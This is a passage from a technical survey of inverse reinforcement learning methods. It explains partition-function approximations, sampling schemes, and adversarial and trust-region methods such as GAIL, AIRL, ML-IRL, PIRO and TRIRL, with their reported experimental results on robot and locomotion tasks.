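
The maximum keeps only the largest term, $\max_\tau \exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau))$. Hoegerman and Losey argue that its error vanishes as $\beta$ approaches infinity, because the best trajectory's term outgrows all the others. This is correct for a finite set of trajectories with a single best one, but in a continuous space the width of the peak also matters, and it can differ between rewards however large $\beta$ is. The horizontal reward falls off five times as steeply as the vertical one, so at large $\beta$ its peak is a fifth as wide, and the maximum understates the odds in favour of the horizontal reward about fivefold. This hardly matters for a cup held at 0 degrees, where the exact and approximate odds both become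 very large. For a cup held at 15 degrees, the maximum gives a belief of 0.5 in the horizontal reward at every $\beta$, while the exact belief approaches 0.83 as $\beta$ grows. A near-perfect demonstrator would almost never hold the cup at that angle, so the maximum is still a reasonable choice for reliable people.

Finding the best trajectory for a given reward is a planning problem that takes considerable computation. The robot no longer has to compute the sum, but it still has to call a solver for every reward it considers.

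### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the uniform draws with draws from another distribution $q(\tau)$, ideally one that favours the few good trajectories that dominate $Z$, and divides by $q$ to correct for the favouritism:

$$Z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^M w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

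The same weights also estimate the feature average that the likelihood gradient needs, as $\sum_j w_j f_{\tau_j} / \sum_j w_j$.

The estimate of $Z$ is correct on average for any $q$ that gives every trajectory some chance, but its variance can be very large. The variance of a single weight is $\int \exp(2R_\theta)/q \; d\tau - Z^2$, which becomes huge if $q$ is tiny somewhere that the reward is high. In the two-step tree, where $Z \approx 18.5$, take a sampler that picks each of the two trajectories with a return of 2 only 0.5% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two poor ones. The poor trajectories have weights of about 5.5 and 2.0, while a good one has a weight of 1,478. With 50 samples, there is a 60% chance of drawing no good trajectory, which gives an estimate near 3.8. Drawing one good trajectory raises the estimate to about 33, so no single run lands close to 18.5,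 even though the average over many runs does.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed sampler. They look for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the behaviour of some baseline policy while matching the expert's average features to within a tolerance. The solution is proportional to $Q(\tau)\exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau)$, where $Q$ is the distribution that the baseline policy produces. If the robot collects trajectories with a policy $\pi$, their weights are

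$$w_j = \frac{U(\tau_j)}{\pi(\tau_j)} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\tau_j}),$$

where $U(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the trajectory's actions under the baseline and the sampling policy. The transition probabilities occur in both the target and the sampler, so they cancel, and the robot doesn't need a model of the dynamics. It also collects its trajectories only once, because a change in $\theta$ changes the weights and leaves the trajectories as they are. Inference needs no solver calls, although the robot still has to run a planner or reinforcement learning at the end to act on the reward.

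On a grid of 2,500 cells with random slips, Boularias and colleagues' method recovered a reward similar to the true one from ten expert demonstrations and ten uniformly random trajectories. Maximum-entropy IRL with a transition model learned from random trajectories failed on the same task, because random starting points made its model inaccurate. On a simulated racetrack, where every race starts from the same line, both methods came close to the expert. Boularias and colleagues also tested their method on ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string up into a cup, using ten recorded human demonstrations and 290 features. Policy search with the learned reward reached a 100% success rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories, averaged over three runs. The search started from other human recordings, slightly altered so that the ball missed, rather than from scratch.

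### Training the sampler

A fixed sampler works if it produces good behaviour often enough, but random torques on a seven-joint arm won't. The best possible $q$ is proportional to $\exp R_\theta(\tau)$. Every weight would then equal $Z$, so a single trajectory would give $Z$ exactly. But to draw from that distribution, the robot has to follow the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, so finding a good sampler means solving the control problem that sampling was supposed to avoid.

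*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) trains the sampler as the reward changes. The learner runs its current controller on the robot a few times and adds the results to all the trajectories collected so far. It uses the weighted gradient to update a neural network cost (a negative reward), then improves the controller under the new cost with one step of a reinforcement learning algorithm. A limit on how far the controller can move in one step keeps it from adapting too much to a poor early cost. With an entropy bonus, the controller converges on the ideal sampling distribution. The method again requires reinforcement learning, but it takes one policy step per round instead of solving each cost from scratch. Adversarial IRL later built on the same alternation between reward and policy updates.

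Because the trajectories come from many successive controllers, the learner divides by the average of all the controllers' densities instead of the density of the controller that produced each trajectory. It also mixes the demonstrations into the sample. Finn and colleagues found that without them, the objective often became unbounded when batches were small. The learner could lower the cost of a demonstration indefinitely because no sampled trajectory was close enough to it to raise the estimate of $Z$. The density that the demonstrations came from is unknown, so the researchers fit a Gaussian to them.

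The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. For placing a plate in a dish rack, it succeeded every time after 90 sampled trajectories, whereas relative entropy IRL failed every time with 100. (With a cost function the researchers wrote by hand, the robot had cracked a plate.) For pouring almonds into a cup at a new position, guided cost learning succeeded 84.7% of the time and relative entropy IRL 10%. More samples wouldn't have helped relative entropy IRL. In simulation, adding samples generally didn't improve the earlier methods, because they drew every sample from the same distribution.

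The 84.7% success rate is for the controller that kept training along with the cost at the new cup position. When the researchers trained a new controller from scratch on the learned cost, the success rate for pouring fell to 34%. The samples concentrate around behaviour that the original controller tried, and the cost is unreliable elsewhere. In such cases, Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. The policy can still pour the almonds into the cup, but discarding the cost defeats the purpose of inferring a reward.

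Later systems use other solvers as the sampler. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves from the current traffic situation. Actions are then sampled in proportion to their exponentiated values. Training took 2,000 gradient steps, and the planner generated new trajectories as the reward changed, which is practical because planning from one situation is much easier than learning a policy for every situation. The learned rewards performed about as well as a hand-tuned one, but the 50 expert trajectories in each scenario came from the same planner, so the study doesn't show how well the method would fit human drivers.

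The weighted estimate is also awkward for learning in real time, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into one term per trajectory. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an upper bound that does split, based on the difference in average cost between the expert's trajectories and the sampled ones. The learner can then update after every new observation instead of waiting for a full batch. The bound holds only if the cost and the sampling density stay within fixed limits, and the learner still has to sample from a controller that it keeps re-optimising.

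### Double Metropolis-Hastings

As an alternative to the three shortcuts, Hoegerman and Losey propose double Metropolis-Hastings, a method from statistics that deals directly with the ratio $Z(\theta)/Z(\theta')$ in the Bayesian sampler's comparison. For one demonstration $\tau$ and a flat prior, it works as follows:

1. Propose a reward $\theta'$ near the current $\theta$.
2. Draw an auxiliary trajectory $\tau'$ from the Boltzmann model under $\theta'$.
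3. Compute how much more probable the demonstration is under $\theta'$ than under $\theta$, and multiply by how much more probable the auxiliary trajectory is under $\theta$ than under $\theta'$.
4. Move to $\theta'$ with that probability, or with certainty if the product is above 1. Otherwise stay at $\theta$.

Written out with its normalisers, the product in step 3 is

$$\frac{P(\tau \mid \theta')}{P(\tau \mid \theta)} \cdot \frac{P(\tau' \mid \theta)}{P(\tau' \mid \theta')} = \frac{e^{R_{\theta'}(\tau)} / Z(\theta')}{e^{R_{\theta}(\tau)} / Z(\theta)} \cdot \frac{e^{R_{\theta}(\tau')} / Z(\theta)}{e^{R_{\theta'}(\tau')} / Z(\theta')}.$$

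The demonstration contributes $Z(\theta)/Z(\theta')$ and the auxiliary trajectory contributes $Z(\theta')/Z(\theta)$, so both normalisers cancel and only four rewards remain to evaluate. The factor $e^{R_\theta(\tau') - R_{\theta'}(\tau')}$ has expectation $Z(\theta)/Z(\theta')$ over draws of $\tau'$, so each auxiliary trajectory gives a one-sample importance-sampling estimate of that ratio.

In the cup example, one sample per step is enough. Suppose the sampler always proposes switching to the other of the two rewards, and call the auxiliary angle $s'$. For a move from vertical to horizontal, the product is $e^{6s'}$, which is never below 1, so the sampler always moves. For a move back to vertical, it is $e^{-6s'}$, and since angles drawn under the vertical reward tend to be large, the sampler accepts 5.2% of these proposals on average. It therefore spends $1/(1 + 0.052)$, or 95%, of its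 steps at the horizontal reward, which matches the exact belief and doesn't require computing a partition function.

Step 2 is now the hard part, because it requires drawing from the Boltzmann model. The abstract of *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* describes an earlier auxiliary-variable scheme that needs exact draws, which take a lot of computation, and may then reject most of its proposals. Double Metropolis-Hastings uses approximate draws instead. An inner sampler starts from one of the person's demonstrations, perturbs it repeatedly, and accepts or rejects each change according to the reward under $\theta'$.

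The inner run has to be long enough that its final trajectory no longer depends on where it started. If it never left the demonstration, $\tau'$ would equal $\tau$, the product would always be 1, and the demonstration would have no effect on the sampler. Each inner step requires the robot to predict the outcome of a trajectory, so 10,000 outer steps with 100 inner steps each would take a million simulated trajectories. These require no solver calls, and no real environment queries if the robot has an accurate model, as Hoegerman and Losey assume. They report that double Metropolis-Hastings took 20% longer than averaging or the maximum for the same number of iterations, but they measured this on the cup, where a trajectory is a single angle. With a physics simulator in the inner loop, the difference could be much larger.

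Given $n$ demonstrations, the published algorithm draws one auxiliary trajectory and counts it $n$ times, whereas an exact version would draw a separate one for each demonstration. The normalisers still cancel, but the sampler no longer converges to exactly the right posterior.

Double Metropolis-Hastings was nevertheless the most accurate method in their tests. In each of three simulated tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee), 100 simulated people gave three demonstrations each, and the robot had to estimate how much each of two features mattered. Double Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest error in every task, both for noisy people ($\beta = 5$) and for consistent ones ($\beta = 25$), and ignoring $Z$ had the highest. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann model exactly, which favours the method that approximates that model most closely.

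Ten real participants then watched a motion they were supposed to teach a robot arm and corrected the arm by hand. They often used one correction to fix the previous one, and the estimates improved when the robot treated a participant's corrections as a connected sequence. This means normalising over whole sequences instead of single trajectories. With that change, double Metropolis-Hastings again had the lowest error, and the resulting motions scored closest to the intended ones. All the methods learned from the same corrections, so the gain in accuracy required no extra human queries. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, and no task tested had more than four features.

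### A normaliser over reward functions

A person can also reveal what they want by writing a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat such a function as evidence about the designer's goals instead of as the goal itself. They assume that a designer with true weights $w$ is exponentially more likely to write proxy weights $\tilde w$ that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

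$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_{\tilde w})}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_{w'})\, dw',$$

where $\phi_{w'}$ lists the average features of a robot that optimises $w'$. The normaliser now runs over every reward the designer could have written, and each term requires a planning run to find $\phi_{w'}$.

One approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues samples a limited number of proxy rewards and plans for each. The resulting features don't depend on $w$, so the learner can reuse them for every candidate. The researchers found that adding the candidate's own term, $\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_w)$, helped. This makes sense because a robot that optimises $w$ does about as well as possible when $w$ is the true reward, so the extra term puts the maximum into the sum. It also requires another planning run per candidate.

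The other approximation replaces the integral over rewards with the ordinary partition function over trajectories, raised to the power $\beta$. This amounts to running the robot on the proxy reward, treating the resulting features as if a person had demonstrated them $\beta$ times, and applying maximum-entropy IRL. With either approximation, adding a constant to every feature total doesn't change the inferred reward, so the "+1" that misled the robot with the cup has no effect.

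The experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid world whose designer did not consider lava because the training map had none. Weights that punish lava and weights that ignore it produce the same behaviour on that map, so the posterior gives them equal probability. A robot that plans for the worst case among its plausible rewards therefore avoids lava. With either approximation, robots entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, but the problem became much harder when the robot saw terrain only through a classifier that had not been trained on lava. The same caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name explicit planning as the bottleneck in the inference.

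### Building Z from a few trajectories

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, cut the sample almost to nothing. Their partition function contains the demonstration $\tau^*$ and a few other trajectories, each the best one under some earlier guess at the cost. In terms of the cost weights $w$ and the feature totals $\Phi$, the learner minimises

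$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_i \exp\big(-w \cdot (\Phi_i - \Phi^*)\big)\Big).$$

This method fits weights so that the demonstration has a lower cost than the known alternative trajectories. Alternatives that are nearly as good as the demonstration under the current weights have more influence. The method doesn't estimate the integral over all trajectories, because it doesn't divide by a sampling density. In most of the experiments, $Z$ has only two terms, one for the demonstration and one for the latest alternative.

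A comparison this small could easily mislead the learner, so it checks each proposed change in the weights separately. An optimal control solver finds the best trajectory under the new cost, and the learner keeps the change if this trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. Otherwise, it shrinks the step to a quarter of its size and tries again, up to ten times.

On a simulated seven-joint arm reaching around four boxes, with 37 cost weights to learn, the method used 14 trajectories and took 22 seconds. A method that keeps adding trajectories to an initial set near the demonstration needed 55 trajectories and 51 seconds. A third method, which used a fixed set of 20, took 100 seconds and learned a cost under which the arm barely moved. Measured by the true cost, the new method's motion was 14% above the optimum, compared with 18% for the 55-trajectory method. Some of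 the trajectories that the new method compared with the demonstration early on went straight through the boxes, which small variations on a good demonstration would never do. From these it learned to assign a high cost to collisions.

Although 14 trajectories is a small sample, each one requires a solver call, and every rejected step requires another. The method therefore suits problems where a good model makes planning take a second or less. Mehrdad and colleagues generated the demonstrations with the same solver and features that the learner used, so the tests include no human noise and no preferences that the 37 weights cannot express. In a simpler task with a moving point, removing the step check, the regularisation and the extra shortened trajectories all at once made the method fail completely.

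## Running less reinforcement learning per reward update

Fourteen solver calls are practical when each takes a second or two, but training a neural network policy for a walking robot can take hours. Many IRL methods therefore keep the loop between reward and policy but update the reward long before the policy is optimal for it. This introduces error because the likelihood gradient depends on the average features of an agent that is soft-optimal for the current reward, and a half-trained agent has different averages. Suppose the expert's average total tilt is 2 and the current penalty on tilt is too harsh, so a fully trained agent would average 1. The gradient for tilt is then $2 - 1 = +1$, and the learner should relax the penalty. If the policy has barely changed since an earlier reward and still averages 5, the estimate is $2 - 5 = -3$, and the learner makes the penalty even harsher.

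### Adversarial IRL

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published in 2016, is the best-known method that accepts this error. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The policy takes a few gradient steps towards behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's, then the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and so on. With unlimited data and perfect training, the discriminator's raw output is

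$$D(s,a) = \log \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the learner visit each state-action pair. GAIL uses $\log \sigma(D)$ as the reward, where $\sigma$ squashes $D$ to a number between 0 and 1.

This reward measures how the current learner differs from the expert, so it changes whenever the learner does. Once the two behave identically, $D$ is zero everywhere and every action earns the same reward, $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$. A new agent trained from scratch on that reward would learn nothing. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability of adversarial methods to these local rewards and to partly trained policies. With exact policies and small enough steps, classical IRL improves its objective in every round, whereas GAIL's performance can rise and fall throughout training.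 GAIL also tends to fail if its discriminator becomes too good, so engineers have to balance the discriminator's training with the policy's.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) tries to get a reusable reward from the same game by restricting the form of the discriminator. The probability it gives to a transition coming from the expert is

$$\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

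At the optimum, $f$ equals the log-probability of the expert's action, which is its soft advantage. $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping and leave a reward $g$ that depends only on the state. In practice the game is still hard to train, and several later studies report poor results with AIRL.

GAIL and AIRL replace each solver call with a few policy updates, which reduces environment queries per reward update. However, they lose the guarantee of steady improvement, and GAIL does not produce a reward that is useful after training.

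### One policy step per reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, also stop the policy's training early, but they control how far it can fall behind. Their method, ML-IRL, keeps a single reward function throughout and improves the likelihood of the demonstrations. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy $\pi_k$ under the current reward $\theta_k$.
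2. Form a new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that chooses actions in proportion to the exponentials of those values.
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert and one from $\pi_{k+1}$, and move $\theta$ along the difference between their reward gradients.

For a linear reward, step 3 is the familiar difference in features, estimated from two trajectories. Its step size is $\alpha_0 / K^\sigma$, where $K$ is the planned number of iterations and $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, so longer runs use smaller steps. The policy then converges faster than the reward moves. Let $e_k$ be the largest gap between the policy's soft Q-values and the optimal ones for the current reward. The proof shows that

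$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + 2L_q \lVert \theta_k - \theta_{k-1} \rVert,$$

where $L_q$ bounds how fast the optimal soft Q-values change with the reward. Each policy step shrinks the old gap by a factor of $\gamma$, and each reward step opens a new one. If the reward keeps moving by $\delta$ per iteration, the gap settles at no more than $2L_q\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $200L_q\delta$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. Small reward steps keep the policy close to optimal, but tasks with long horizons need very small ones.

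With $\sigma = 1/2$, the average squared gradient of the likelihood falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ iterations, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations. For a linear reward, the likelihood is concave and the method approaches the global optimum, but for a neural network the theorem guarantees only a point where the gradient is close to zero.

The proof assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and smooth, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under any policy, and that the soft Q-values in step 1 are exact. The second assumption rules out irreversible events, such as breaking a cup. Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, but on a robot it still takes many environment steps, so in practice Zeng and colleagues use a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

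On five simulated locomotion tasks with a single expert trajectory each, the better of ML-IRL's two versions for each task achieved 84% to 101% of the expert's return, while GAIL achieved 19% to 78%. The researchers trained every method until it converged, so the scores don't measure how many environment queries ML-IRL saved. To test whether the reward transfers, they learned it on a simulated four-legged robot and then used it to train a policy for the same robot with disabled legs. The policy scored 188 with ML-IRL's reward, 130 with AIRL's and 320 with the true reward.

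### Limiting each change in the reward

ML-IRL's guarantee covers only averages over a whole run, so a single reward update can still make the demonstrations less likely. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by limiting each reward change. They modelled this on trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far a reinforcement learning policy can move in one update.

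Let $\tilde L(\theta)$ be the expert's return under the new reward minus the return of the old policy, entropy bonus included. This is easy to compute because it doesn't require a new policy. Near the old reward it closely tracks the likelihood $L(\theta)$, and further away the error is bounded:

$$L(\theta) \ge \tilde L(\theta) - C\,\Delta(\theta), \qquad \Delta(\theta) = \max_{s,a} \lvert r_\theta(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a) \rvert.$$

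If the learner picks the $\theta$ that maximises the right-hand side, and solves for the exact policy afterwards, the likelihood can never fall.

The problem is that $C$ is too large, at least $2|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)^2$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. Changing the reward by at most $\Delta$ at every step changes any discounted return by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, so $\tilde L$ can rise by at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. For four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the gain is at most $200\Delta$ and the penalty is at least $80{,}000\Delta$. The penalty exceeds the gain for every $\gamma$ and any number of actions, so the maximum is always at the old reward. Taken literally, the rule keeps the likelihood from falling by never changing the reward. The policy version avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the square of a small step, so the gain from a small enough step always exceeds the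 penalty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge only that $C$ is often too large and makes the updates too small.

The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient. It raises the coefficient if the reward changed by more than a target amount in the last round, and lowers it if the reward changed by much less. PIRO also measures the change on sampled data instead of taking the maximum over all states and actions, and trains the policy with several rounds of soft actor-critic. No theorem covers this version, so the evidence for it is experimental.

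The evidence for PIRO is fairly strong. On nine simulated tasks, almost all with a single expert trajectory, it beat every other method on eight and came third on the ninth. In the largest of three mazes it scored 8.8, against 11.5 for the expert and 3.4 for the next best method. On a task with a robotic hand and a pen, it scored only 254, against the expert's 1,063. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, about the same as ML-IRL, while GAIL took 3 to 14. PIRO also replaces full solver calls with partial ones, but it spends more computation on each round to make training stable. Chen and colleagues warn that PIRO may be unsuitable where environment queries are expensive, because it needs fresh trajectories from the current policy.

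### Correcting the reward to fit the policy

In trust region inverse reinforcement learning (TRIRL), Diwan and colleagues train the policy a little and then adjust the reward until the policy is optimal for it, instead of training the policy until it is optimal for the new reward.

TRIRL starts with a reward of zero and a uniformly random policy, which is soft-optimal for it. In round $i$ it has a reward $r_i$ and a soft-optimal policy $\pi_i$ for that reward. It trains a discriminator $D_i$ as GAIL does, but mixes the output into the existing reward instead of replacing it:

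$$\tilde r = (1-\epsilon)\, r_i + \epsilon \lambda D_i.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets how much matching the expert matters relative to entropy. Classical IRL would now solve for the soft-optimal policy under $\tilde r$. TRIRL only searches near $\pi_i$, in a trust region defined by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old policies. Its main theorem identifies the reward for which the resulting policy is soft-optimal, and the proof is short:

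1. Replace the limit on the divergence with a penalty of weight $\eta$. The new policy maximises its expected reward under $\tilde r$, plus its entropy, minus $\eta$ times its divergence from $\pi_i$.
2. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_i$ over the new policy's actions. Its first part is negative entropy, so the objective becomes $(1+\eta)$ times the entropy plus the expected value of $\tilde r + \eta \log \pi_i$.
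3. Dividing by $1+\eta$ doesn't change which policy is best. The new policy is therefore soft-optimal for the reward $(\tilde r + \eta \log \pi_i)/(1+\eta)$.
4. Because $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for $r_i$, its log-probabilities are soft advantages: $\log \pi_i(a \mid s) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')] - V_i(s)$. Everything after $r_i$ is potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect the policy, so one can drop it.
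5. What remains is $(\tilde r + \eta r_i)/(1+\eta)$. Substituting the formula for $\tilde r$ gives

$$r_{i+1} = (1-\epsilon')\, r_i + \epsilon' \lambda D_i, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta}.$$

This is the original reward update with a smaller step. The policy is optimal for the updated reward without further training, so the next round again starts with a matching reward and policy.

A single decision illustrates the correction. Suppose the arm can go left or right, and the current reward is zero for both, so the policy is 50/50. The updated reward $\tilde r$ is 2 for left and 0 for right. A full solve would make the arm go left 88% of the time. With $\eta = 3$, the penalised policy weights left by $e^{2/4}$ and right by 1, so it goes left 62% of the time. Applying only a quarter of the reward update gives left a reward of 0.5, and the soft-optimal policy for that reward also goes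 left 62% of the time.

The theorem holds only if TRIRL solves the penalised problem exactly. This is still a reinforcement learning problem, but its solution lies close to the starting point. Steady improvement also needs an accurate discriminator and a small enough step, because the accompanying proof shows only that the update points in an improving direction. The best-performing version departs further from the theory by enforcing the limit separately in every state and using the largest penalty weight it finds. The limit needs tuning because training can fail to converge if it is too loose and become extremely slow if it is too strict.

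Diwan and colleagues tested TRIRL on eight tasks: five with standard simulated bodies, one with a four-legged robot called the Go2, and walking and running with a humanoid called the G1. The G1 demonstrations were human motion capture without actions, and the other tasks each had 30 trajectories from a trained policy. The baselines were GAIL, AIRL and four more recent imitation methods, one of which was run only on the standard bodies and left out of the aggregate scores. Over 20 random seeds per task, TRIRL's interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 0.79 on a scale where the expert scores 1. GAIL came second with 0.33. The "2.4x" in the paper's abstract is the ratio of these two scores, so it measures imitation quality, not speed. A version of TRIRL that follows the theory more closely scored 0.63. The comparison didn't include ML-IRL or PIRO.

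The correction seems to account for much of the gain. TRIRL performed poorly without it, and so did GAIL with TRIRL's policy optimiser. Diwan and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards could train new policies from scratch, using a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in learned features. Guided cost learning failed this test on the pouring task. The scores below are relative to the expert. The changed environments are a flipped maze, an ant-like robot with disabled front legs, and a running robot in a headwind or in Martian gravity.

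| Task | Method | During training | Retrained from scratch | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half Cheetah | TRIRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 (wind), 0.30 (gravity) |
| | AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 (wind), −0.10 (gravity) |
| Hopper | TRIRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested |
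| | AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

TRIRL's rewards work much better than AIRL's for retraining a policy, though performance still drops by about 30% on Ant. TRIRL reduces solver calls but not environment steps. Training took tens of millions of steps on the standard bodies and up to 300 million on the G1. On Ant, TRIRL took 71 to 82 seconds per million steps, depending on how many old discriminators it kept, while GAIL took 51.

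### Starting from the expert's states

Even a partial policy update can require a lot of exploration if the agent has to find the reward first. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a binary tree in which the expert always goes left and only the leftmost leaf has a true reward. During training, the learner's estimated reward may also place a bonus on some other leaf. With 20 decisions there are over a million leaves, and an agent that explores without guidance may have to visit most of them after each reward update.

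Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that standard IRL can need a number of environment steps exponential in the length of the task. They avoid this by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations. One of their algorithms, MMDP, works backwards from the last time step. It places the agent in states the expert reached at that step, tries random actions and picks a policy whose returns match the expert's. It then moves one step earlier, tries random actions there, follows the policies it has already chosen to the end, and picks a policy for that step in the same way. In the tree, this means comparing left and right once at each of the 20 states on the expert's path. The number of environment steps per stage grows with the cube of the task's length and the square of the number of actions, rather than exponentially.

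MMDP trains the agent on the expert's states, but the agent later has to act from its own. An early mistake can take it to a state it never trained on, so an average training error of $\bar\epsilon$ can reduce the return by up to $\bar\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. With an error of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is a loss of 10 out of a possible 100. Behaviour cloning has the same worst case, but MMDP can do better because it takes the agent's own later mistakes into account. For example, if the agent tends to slip down a row at the second step and only the bottom row is bad, MMDP learns to move up a row first, while cloning copies the expert and goes straight. Swamy and colleagues also propose FILTER, which limits how much errors compound by starting some episodes from expert states and others from the normal starting point.

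These methods reduce environment queries but assume that the agent can be reset to any state the expert visited. This is easy in a simulator, but Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can start a real robot halfway through a backflip. The resets also depend on demonstrations that cover the task well. When Chen and colleagues provided a single trajectory, FILTER scored below behaviour cloning on all five locomotion tasks.

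### Expert data and pessimism

An alternative that needs no resets is to train the agent on the expert's experience as well as its own. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes HyPE, which estimates action values from a mixture of the agent's and the expert's transitions, relabelled with the current reward. The agent therefore learns about valuable states before it reaches them.

Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding 16 demonstrations to the learner's stored experience. On four locomotion tasks, the learner reached 90% of the expert's return after 140 to 299 iterations of 5,000 environment steps each. Without the demonstrations, it needed 331 iterations on one task, only slightly more than with them, and did not reach 90% on the other three. The agent still explores when it has expert data, though. In the tree, it sees that going left is good, but it learns that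 going right is bad only by trying it.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, so it has to avoid actions that look good only because the data contain no evidence against them. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they give low values to actions outside the data. Wu and colleagues use a pessimistic algorithm in the inner loop. Since the expert never goes right in the tree, going right gets the lowest possible value, and the agent ignores the rest of the tree. The learner still collects new trajectories in each round and adds them to the dataset, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

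With conservative Q-learning as the offline algorithm, the pessimistic learner reached and held 90% of the expert's return in 48 to 107 iterations, compared with 92 to 597 for the learner that only mixes in expert data. Results varied with the offline algorithm, and two of the four slowed learning on one task. In a maze that requires long exploration, the pessimistic learner reached 97% of the expert's score, while the mixing-only learner reached 21%.

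Mixing and pessimism both use more human queries to reduce environment queries. The main pessimism experiments, for example, used about 64 expert trajectories per task. Pessimism also assumes that the learner can do what the expert did. A robot with a shorter arm than the demonstrator's might have to carry the cup along a different path, which a pessimistic learner would tend to avoid.

### Shorter planning horizons

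Shortening the planning horizon also reduces the solver's computation. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) find that planning over a shorter horizon than the expert's often gives better results as well as faster ones. They explain that with a long horizon, small changes to the reward can produce many different policies, some of which overfit a small set of demonstrations. A shorter horizon reduces overfitting by allowing fewer policies. They recommend estimating the horizon together with the reward rather than fixing it in advance.

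Shortening the planning horizon reduces the computation in each solver call and can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but it assumes that the consequences that matter come soon. Suppose the expert lifts the cup early to clear a box ten steps ahead. A learner that plans three steps ahead can't connect the lift with the box, so it may infer a reward for height. The resulting policy would work on this table, but the reward would wrongly favor lifting the cup on a table without a box.

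### Route learning in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) avoids that problem by using little computation to plan beyond the horizon, instead of ignoring what lies there. Like Ziebart and colleagues' work in Pittsburgh, it infers drivers' preferences from their routes, but on a road network with 200 million states instead of 300,000.

Maximum-entropy IRL computes the soft value of each road segment by summing over all routes to the destination. The usual backward pass starts with a value only at the destination and extends outwards one segment per step, so reaching a distant origin takes many steps. The Google method first uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the best route from each segment quickly, then starts from those routes' rewards. Each best route is one of the routes in the sum, so this starting point is always closer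 to the soft value than the usual one.

The method then runs only $H$ steps of the soft backward pass. This models a driver who makes $H$ random, Boltzmann-style choices and then follows the best route. Setting $H$ to infinity gives maximum-entropy IRL, $H = 1$ gives the action-level Boltzmann model used in Bayesian IRL, and $H = 0$ gives maximum-margin planning, an older method that compares the demonstration only with the best route. To fit the map into memory, the researchers also split the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and merged segments where a driver has no choice of turn.

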